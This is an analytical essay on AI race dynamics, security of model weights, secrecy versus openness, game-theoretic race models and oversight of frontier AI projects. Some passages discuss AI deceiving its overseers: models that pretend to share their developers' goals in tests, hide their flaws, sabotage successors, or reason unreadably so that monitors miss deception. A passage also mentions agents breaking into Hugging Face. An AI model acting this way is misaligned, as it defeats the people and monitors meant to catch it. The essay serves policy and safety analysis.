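The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, for example by Shamir's secret sharing. If any six of the nine countries should be able to rebuild the key, a computer would pick a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each country a different point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial, but five leave every possible key equally likely. A thief would therefore have to compromise six governments to read a stored copy. But somebody has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief could steal them then.

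Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, so that no member could take sole control of the project. Saboteurs could exploit each of these switches. If an enemy had an independent 5% chance each year of gaining control of each government's switch, it would have a 37% chance each year of gaining control of at least one.

The Manhattan Project also showed the danger of relying on a partner's vetting. Fuchs came to Los Alamos through Britain, whose vetting the Americans had accepted. Yudkowsky's warning about weak partners in a merger also applies to an international AGI project, which would have at least nine partners. Forethought's plan would give well-behaved non-members a share of the profits to reduce the motive for theft, but its author has since become more hesitant about the whole idea.

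### Sabotage of a visible project

A state or international project couldn't hide its data centres from satellites. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this visibility makes any open attempt to build superintelligence first self-defeating. They were responding to a US commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

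Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage the project before it finishes, because China might perish with everyone else if the project lost control of its AI, and would be at America's mercy if the project kept control. They expect the United States to do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

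Sabotage could begin with spies or hackers who quietly degrade a training run. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so the victims might not notice. If that failed, the attacker could disable the cooling or the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying the site would make construction three to five times slower and wouldn't keep out insiders or hackers. The total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

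Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the kind of security that Aschenbrenner and Nevo want. They would protect AI against terrorists and ideological insiders, but consider protection against a superpower implausible. Such protection could take years to build and would drive away foreign researchers who couldn't get a clearance. They say that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They also think that this level of security would alarm rivals and make an attack more likely.

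For deterrence to work, a government has to know when a rival has gone too far. It can detect a missile launch, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a dangerous AI. The government may wait until it is too late to stop the rival, or act too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections and clearly communicated steps of escalation. These would help, but inspectors can't be sure what a model will be able to do either.

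Sabotage may also only delay its target. Stuxnet, the computer worm the paper cites as a precedent, destroyed Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme.

A private company that was about to build superintelligence would face the same threat as a state project, because China would have the same reasons to fear it and commercial data centres are no harder to bomb. If MAIM is right, the danger comes from having a large lead that others can see. A careful project needs such a lead for its safety work, so it would have to persuade rivals that it wouldn't use the AI against them.

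### An agreement to stop

A worldwide halt would remove the need for one project to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose one led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

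The proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones, and keep any group larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities.

Governments would also have to restrict research, because better methods could soon make any fixed limit on computation ineffective. If better methods keep cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 calculations could match one of today's 10^24 runs after four years. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

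Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues agree that trust wouldn't be enough. Their plan gives inspectors physical access to chips and allows sanctions or stronger measures against violators.

A halt wouldn't end the need for secrecy. Existing weights would still be worth stealing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might leak what they saw. They also concede that the political will for an agreement doesn't yet exist, and suggest that governments start with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency.

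## How knowledge of rivals' progress changes the race

An inspector who visits a data centre could leak how to build the model, which helps a rival catch up, or how far the project has got. A leak about progress may change how carefully both sides work, even though it doesn't improve the rival's AI. A rival may drop its safety tests to get ahead if it learns it is a month behind, or give up racing if it learns it is five years behind. Economists and philosophers have studied this second kind of leak with game theory, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the race.

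### A model of the race

Most later work starts from a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Their race has four rules:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Safety costs speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
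4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. With *e* = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

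Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants the highest safety level that won't tempt the follower to undercut it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

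| Enmity | Leader's advantage | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

When enmity is 1, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. The leader still wins, but with a more dangerous AI. The formula expresses the informal argument about lead time and adds the effect of enmity. Because the lead is divided by enmity, halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. A careful project could therefore gain as much safety from making rivals less afraid of its success as from getting further ahead of them.

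### When less knowledge is safer

Armstrong and colleagues also analysed the private case, in which each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), so less capable teams take more risk.

In the remaining case, teams don't even know their own capability. AI researchers were in roughly this position in 2013. They knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal at a safety level of *µ*/(*e* × *n*), again capped at 1.

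For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Enmity | Maximum capability *µ* | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that might be in front has a lot to lose by skimping on safety. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when capability matters a lot compared with risk-taking (a high *µ*), but it can be safer when both *µ* and enmity are low.

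When capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both teams are. As *µ* grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

In a single race with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, suppose the leader's capability is 1.5. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Now suppose everyone learns both teams' capabilities, which stay the same. If the rival's is 1.4, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the rival's is 0.3, the leader can choose total safety.

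More teams usually make disaster more likely. With the same *e* and *µ* but five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 60% when no team has any information, and to 67% in both other cases. A theft that brings several governments into the race would therefore do harm even if none of them overtook the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer model, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

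### What the simple model leaves out

The analysis leaves out spying, even though a project would most likely lose both kinds of secret that way. A thief who copies the leader's model learns exactly how good it is, while the leader may learn nothing about the thief.

Suppose that, in the last example, the rival at 0.3 secretly steals enough to reach 1.4. The leader, unaware, still chooses a safety level of 0.75, which gives it a score of 0.75. The thief can work this out and wins with a safety level just under 0.65, so the chance of disaster rises from 25% to about 35%. If the leader discovers the theft and both teams know it, the chance rises to 90%. The leader therefore does better here not to notice the theft. That is hard to believe as advice, and it follows from the assumption that the leader can respond only by cutting its own safety. A real project that discovered a theft could fix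 the vulnerability, warn its government or negotiate with the thief.

The model also leaves out negotiation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium, but add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such an agreement would need. So a project that hides its progress to avoid a close race may also make it harder to negotiate an end to it.

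The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real developers don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A team that overestimates its precautions could cause a disaster without meaning to take a large risk.

Finally, the assumption that there is one winner, and that only its precautions matter, is unrealistic. AI companies build one model after another, and a company in second place can also cause an accident.

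### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) most directly challenges the finding about information. It keeps most of the earlier model but drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Instead, a higher score only makes a team more likely to win, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. With two teams, the leading team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If the gap is 0.1, the leading team wins about 65% of the time when *m* is 6 and more than 99% when *m* is 50.

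As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level in the public case approaches *d*/*e*, as in the 2013 model. At lower values of *m*, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. In the plotted example, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer below that.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees a win. Two close rivals who know each other's capabilities respond immediately by becoming more careful. When capabilities are private, weak teams keep taking risks for longer, since a small change in *m* makes little difference to their chances. At every level of luck, the race is still at least as safe when teams don't know their own capabilities as when each team knows only its own.

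Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side gets less of the benefit from its own caution and the loser is often the weaker and more reckless side.

The effect of knowing rivals' progress depends on how decisive the AI race is. Decisiveness is probably low early on, when researchers are still looking for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. The race for the atomic bomb shifted from low to high decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. If AI has followed the same course, a project has more reason to hide its exact position now than it had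 in 2013. But nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, and a follower with less computing power might still win through a lucky discovery.

### What rivals believed in past races

Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. If others had felt as he did, American knowledge of the German programme might have prevented the race. Such knowledge would not have stopped everyone, since the Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany would lose.

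Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how false beliefs can do the same damage. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

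The satellite race went differently because the Soviet Union proved what it could do. President Eisenhower hadn't made the American satellite programme a priority until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States put up its first satellite four months later. Accurate news that the rival was slightly ahead sped up the race, as the 2013 model would predict. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and had built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race.

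These examples fit the theory quite well, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it. The danger in the missile race also came mainly from the number of weapons, whereas the models concern teams that skip precautions while inventing something. Khrushchev's example may be the most useful for a careful AI project. A claim to be far ahead discourages rivals only if they believe it and think they can't catch up, and proving it requires revealing some information.

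Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a country that is behind will use a risky technology before it has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind isn't very capable, it waits unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is one way to catch up, so in this model stealing the technology could lead a cautious follower to use it before it is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the work as finding that a larger lead increases the danger when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A careful project with very hostile rivals therefore can't assume that a longer lead is safer.

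### When rivals can respond to each other

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

Economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia have since written two papers on this problem. They object that in the 2013 model every team decides only once, so no team can watch a rival and respond. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better of the two AIs gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

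Even firms that care only about profit may then hold back together, because each knows that the other would start racing if it cheated. This works only if they can detect cheating. The researchers assume that a firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time before release. If that time is six months and a firm doing safety research advances at half its top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps its lead.

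How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, the firms race even if the delay is very short. When it is high enough, they can hold back together however long the delay. In between, they can do so only if models don't stay hidden for too long. The independent evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies to check for safety problems could also shorten the delay by reporting progress before release. A shorter delay makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that each expect the other to race may go on racing at any level of transparency.

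This result is compatible with the 2013 one because the two models concern different uses of information. In the 2013 model, a team that learned of a close rival could respond only by cutting corners. Here, a firm can use the same news to check whether its rival is keeping to a slower pace, and being able to check lets the firm go slowly too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that better information about a rival can do harm before it does good. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because neither expects the other to notice a stop in time and follow. Faster news gives each firm a reason to wait until its rival has definitely stopped before stopping itself. When each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational,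 a small improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the outcome in which both stop early, while a larger improvement restores it. A weak inspection system might then be worse than none, though the exact range in which this happens depends on the model.

Both papers rely on firms fearing disaster enough to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse disaster doesn't make anyone more careful if a rival's AI would cause the same catastrophe, because a player then loses as much by waiting as by going first. Daniel Kokotajlo also expects rivals to race regardless of what they know about each other. The main disagreement is whether one developer's restraint would change what the others do. If it would, each developer has a reason to let the others see its restraint; otherwise, hiding progress at least keeps rivals from learning how close the race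 is.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from real people. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Their position in the race predicted their unsafe choices much better than the level of risk or their personal attitude to risk did. This supports the idea that news about who is ahead can change behaviour even when the danger stays the same. But the risk in this game fell on the individual player, whereas an AI disaster would also harm a developer's rivals. Company directors may also behave differently from people in an experiment.

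### Four kinds of openness

A project can share some kinds of information and withhold others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separately considers the effects of developers sharing their science and code, safety methods, capabilities and goals.

Sharing science and code makes the race closer, since developers with the same methods differ mainly in computing power and data. A closer race leaves the leader less time to work on safety, which is why Bostrom favoured staying open at first and closing later. He thought openness did much less harm in 2017 than it would near the end of the race, because most of what developers published then would have spread anyway before it mattered.

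He saw one serious drawback in closing later. Developers who promise to share everything give their rivals less reason to fear losing, which amounts to lowering *e*. But rivals have no reason to trust that promise if the developers can stop sharing at the critical moment. OpenAI initially made openness part of its public identity and now keeps most of its methods secret, so a rival today would probably be right to doubt a similar promise.

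Bostrom considered openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favoured openness about goals and about who controls a project. He also suggested that developers could own shares in one another or set up joint research ventures, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners. In the 2013 model, these measures reduce enmity without reducing the lead, and they are among the few ways a careful project can improve its safety without having to keep anyone out.

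He was least sure about capabilities. If outsiders know what AI can do, governments and the public can prepare, and a government can see when it might want to take over a project. But with the 2013 model in mind, he thought the same knowledge might make the race worse. The later models don't settle the matter, because in them the effect depends on how decisive the race is and whether developers can respond to what they learn.

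If a project announced its position only when it was far ahead, rivals would soon notice the pattern and take its silence to mean that the race was close. To avoid this, the project would have to decide in advance whether to report its progress and then keep to that decision, even when the news was most likely to make a rival speed up.

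## What secrecy does to safety research and oversight

A project that hides its work from rivals also hides its mistakes from people who might point them out. This is a serious drawback for a project meant to get an AI's goals right. But secrecy can also help safety research, because it stops careless developers from using what the researchers learn about making AI more capable. MIRI kept most of its research private for that reason, and later described how it went.

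### MIRI's private research

MIRI started several new lines of research in 2017. In the *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained why most of the results would stay private. He called the work "deconfusion", meaning the search for concepts that let people think clearly about a problem they can't yet state precisely.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger of publishing. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which shows how large rounding errors can get. It doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventor could publish it without speeding anything up. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat on its own, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability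 theory, and he thought it might take a very long time to find out.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would be shared. Under the new policy they could have an idea first and worry about its consequences later, before publishing it. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished thoughts to outsiders, and Soares doubted that outsiders were getting much from these explanations.

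Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, and would get less criticism from scientists elsewhere. Donors would have less evidence that the work deserved their money. Other groups couldn't build on the results, and might waste time rediscovering them. He still thought MIRI would make faster progress overall with secrecy.

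In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote, in the comments under Yudkowsky's document on adequate projects, that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares knew of a new direction promising enough to work on themselves, and that MIRI was now pushing to share more of its thinking. By 2024 MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority.

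This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Most attempts at a problem this hard would probably fail even if the research were published, and Soares didn't list secrecy among the possible causes. But outsiders can't examine the unpublished work to find out what went wrong, so someone else may repeat the failed work.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes how secrecy affected a later MIRI team. Kwa joined the team, which Soares mentored, in September 2022. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because he thought they were too close to ideas that would make AI more capable. Team members needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. Since the point of the project was to learn how Soares thought, they often couldn't tell which of their own ideas came from his. Kwa says the long conversations needed to settle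 this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

The team eventually described its work to Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

The secrecy was meant to stop a useful way of thinking from spreading through other safety researchers to OpenAI. Kwa later estimated a 2.5% to 7.5% chance that talking to those researchers would have done this kind of harm, and stressed that the numbers were very rough. He would have preferred to work openly until the team produced something impressive, and only then go private. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, disagreed. He found the rules basically reasonable and the mentoring extremely valuable, though he thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

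Kwa's proposal suits a team that is stuck, because such a team has little to leak and a lot to gain from criticism. It is riskier for a team making progress, because that team may recognise a dangerous result only after publishing most of the steps to it.

### Kantrowitz on errors that powerful people protect

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, made a more general case against secrecy in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He argued that a country that develops its technology openly will end up ahead of more secretive rivals.

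His main reason is that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. Anyone can fix an ordinary error without embarrassing somebody important, but powerful people want to keep a "cherished" error to protect their prestige, careers or budgets. At an AI company, this might be a flawed safety technique that the chief scientist invented. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal. In a secret project, the critic can't call on outside experts, so the dispute becomes a political fight that the more powerful side usually wins.

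Kantrowitz also thought secrecy encouraged waste and corruption, since officials behave worse when nobody can check their decisions. He expected each secret project to pass its bad habits on to the next. But he accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. People who are used to open criticism keep up the habit for a while after their work becomes secret, and an emergency discourages them from abusing secrecy. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

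The essay contains few examples and even fewer sources, and critics have raised some good objections. The NSA had worked in secret for decades when it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. Private companies also develop products in secret without obviously declining. The critics accept that secrecy has drawbacks but see no clear evidence that these get worse over time. If they don't, a project can stay secret for as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

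If Kantrowitz is right, a friendly AI project should stay open for as long as it safely can. A few weeks of secrecy near the end would do little damage, but decades of private work would give its members time to make errors and grow attached to them.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that even a few months of secrecy could be disastrous if somebody decides during those months whether an AGI is safe. He guessed that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected the first company with an AGI to use it to automate its own research and to hide it for longer, because the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

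In that case, only a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early, even if its leaders have bad intentions. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them could leak.

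He thinks this small group would most likely approve a misaligned AI. Some alignment failures are easy to find and fix, but in others the AI tries to stop people from noticing. A single such failure could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions. An AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals would behave well in tests, and even one that really shares them might stop following them when its circumstances change. The group would also be in a hurry and would want to believe that it hadn't taken a huge risk.

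Kokotajlo gives an example of the choices an AGI project would face. Engineers might propose retraining the AI so that people could read its high-level thoughts. This would take a lot of time and money and make the AI less powerful, and it might not work. A small group that feared losing the race could easily persuade itself not to try. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had to calculate whether the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

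If the AI turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have enormous power. They could use it to take over the US government, or for lesser abuses that are easier to imagine. For example, leaders who feared being put on trial for reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid prosecution.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out about an American AGI even if the American public didn't, just as Stalin found out about the Manhattan Project. He had also assumed that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to seize power.

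He also realised that a project can be open in many ways without releasing its weights or code. He is less confident about particular policies than about the general argument, but he suggests that:

- chief executives promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they could;
- companies publish their best internal results on every important capability once their models reach a certain score on agreed tests;
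- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally;
- each company publishes a safety case, a written argument that its AI doesn't endanger the public, and keeps it up to date;
- employees can criticise the safety case in public without asking the company first.

The same few people would still make the decisions, but Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking their reasoning.

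A simple calculation shows when giving so many people access would help. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of noticing an easy flaw, a 0.05% chance of noticing a hard one, and a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret within a year. These numbers are invented, and we assume the chances are independent.

| People with access | Someone notices the easy flaw | Someone notices the hard flaw | Someone leaks within a year |
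|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 14% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain | 99% | Almost certain |

Three hundred people are nearly enough to find the easy flaw, and the other 9,700 mostly add to the risk of leaks. Finding the hard flaw takes thousands of people, and an AI that hides its flaws would have flaws that are hard to find. An outside researcher who can only question the model has much less to leak than an insider who knows how the company trained it. The 30 insiders are probably worse at finding flaws than the table suggests, because they share a boss and many of the same assumptions.

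### What disclosure would tell rivals

Kokotajlo's answer about spying applies mainly to governments. In the comments under *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader doubts that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If that is right, the disclosures Kokotajlo proposes would tell rival companies a lot they didn't already know. Internal test results would show them which research direction to follow and help them raise money for it. Rivals could also distil the models that outside researchers used.

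Another commenter replies that this is a good reason for a company not to disclose on its own, but a weaker objection to a disclosure rule that binds everyone. Such a rule would do harm if companies spend less on safety when their competitors are closer. The commenter also thinks investors and people in the industry already know most of what is happening. The public hears the same claims but can dismiss them as hype, because no credible source confirms them.

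Limits on use would make distillation much harder. Distilling a model like DeepSeek's R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. A rival that secretly controlled 100 of the 10,000 research accounts could collect that many in about nine days if each account produced 50 tokens a second. If the company limited each account to a million tokens a month, the rival would need 40 months. Honest researchers would face the same limit, which could be a nuisance for anyone testing how the model behaves in long tasks.

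The first commenter argues that information would ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way. But companies that spend heavily on secrecy may also be the ones that spend heavily on safety, so forced disclosure could most reduce the lead of the developers who were using it best. The commenter calls this a fairly weak consideration and still thinks transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

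Another reader doubts that disclosure would spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals holds the power and there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of everyone on Earth. On this view, publicity might only alert a government that wants to take control of the project. Kokotajlo's case for outside safety research doesn't depend on whether disclosure spreads power, since more people could still look for flaws.

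### Publishing safety research without the rest

Kokotajlo's disclosures mostly concern what an AI can do and why the company believes it is safe, and don't include how to train it. A careful project could likewise try to publish its safety methods, test results and accidents while keeping its training methods secret.

Accident reports are the easiest safety information to publish. When METR reported on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers learned what to look for in their own tests, but little about how to train a better model. The company does have to fix the vulnerability before the report is published. Test results are harder to publish, because publishing them alerts governments to new dangers but also shows rivals what is possible.

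Safety methods are the hardest to sort into what to publish and what to keep secret. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. This resembles Soares's example of probability theory, though the effect was more direct. Methods that check a finished model, such as software that monitors its actions, are probably safer to publish than methods that change how it learns. But publishing even these can help an attacker or a misaligned AI avoid being caught.

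Conjecture, an AI safety company, adopted a written policy on what its staff could share and with whom. The company conceded that secrecy can hurt productivity, but hoped that organisations with similar policies could talk to each other more confidently because both sides would know the rules. Clear rules might have saved Kwa's team some of its long conversations, but they don't help anyone predict where a new idea will lead.

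How much a project should publish also depends on whether it expects to build AGI first. If it finishes first, it can use its unpublished safety methods on that AGI. If a rival finishes first, those methods help only if the rival has them. For a project with a 20% chance of finishing first, there is an 80% chance that secrecy would keep its safety methods from the developer who needs them. Such a project might do better to publish even a method that speeds everyone up slightly, provided that the winner would use it.

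### Safety staff outside the compartment

Compartments can hide problems from a company's own safety staff. Suppose one team trains a model to keep its written reasoning short to save money, while another team relies on a monitor that reads this reasoning for signs of deception. If the teams are in separate compartments, neither may realise that the monitor now has less to read. At RAND's higher insight security levels, information moves between compartments through summaries on request, but this doesn't solve the problem because nobody knows to ask for one.

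The project could let a few safety reviewers see into every compartment. They would be among its most dangerous potential leakers, but the added risk is small. If 20 people can already see everything and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, adding five reviewers raises the yearly chance of a complete leak from about 2% to 2.5%. The reviewers also need the authority to delay a training run, or finding a problem won't help much.

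A rule that stops staff from leaking methods can also stop them from telling outsiders about a danger they think their managers are ignoring. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account.

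Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the dismissed employees are right without seeing what the employees shared. A company needs to punish careless handling of its secrets, but it could also use an accusation of carelessness as an excuse to get rid of critics. Even if OpenAI was justified, staff who don't know the reason for the dismissals may be less willing to report a problem. A project could reduce this risk by naming, in advance, outsiders whom any employee may contact about safety without permission.

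A government office could serve this purpose and receive reports too sensitive to publish. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The office doesn't have to publish the reports, so a company can describe an incident in more detail than it would in public. Such an office doesn't solve the problem Kokotajlo described, where the officials who hear the warning are part of the project.

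### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while the company is still using it internally. And some dangers come from the company's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some uses of a model, which a tester can't discover by asking the model questions. Apollo, which tests AI models, was then preparing to work as an embedded evaluator and stood to gain from this advice, but the argument is sound.

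In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team this access.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms on which six METR employees work inside Anthropic. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic has no veto and can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. METR's other staff can't see the team's work, even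 if they work with Anthropic on something else.

This is a good way to show outsiders something without giving secrets away, and it adds little security risk. By the invented 0.1% figure, adding six people to a thousand who know the company's methods would raise the yearly chance of a leak by about a fifth of a percentage point. METR's reputation also depends on criticising Anthropic when criticism is deserved.

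The main gap in what Anthropic shares with evaluators such as METR is the design of its models. Anthropic generally withholds this because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though it says it tries to share the information when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding designs protects the kind of research idea that is easiest to steal. But some designs could make a model much harder to monitor, for example by letting it do most of its reasoning without writing anything that people can read. METR would need to know about such a design to judge the risk, and would have to rely on Anthropic to recognise that the design was important enough to share.

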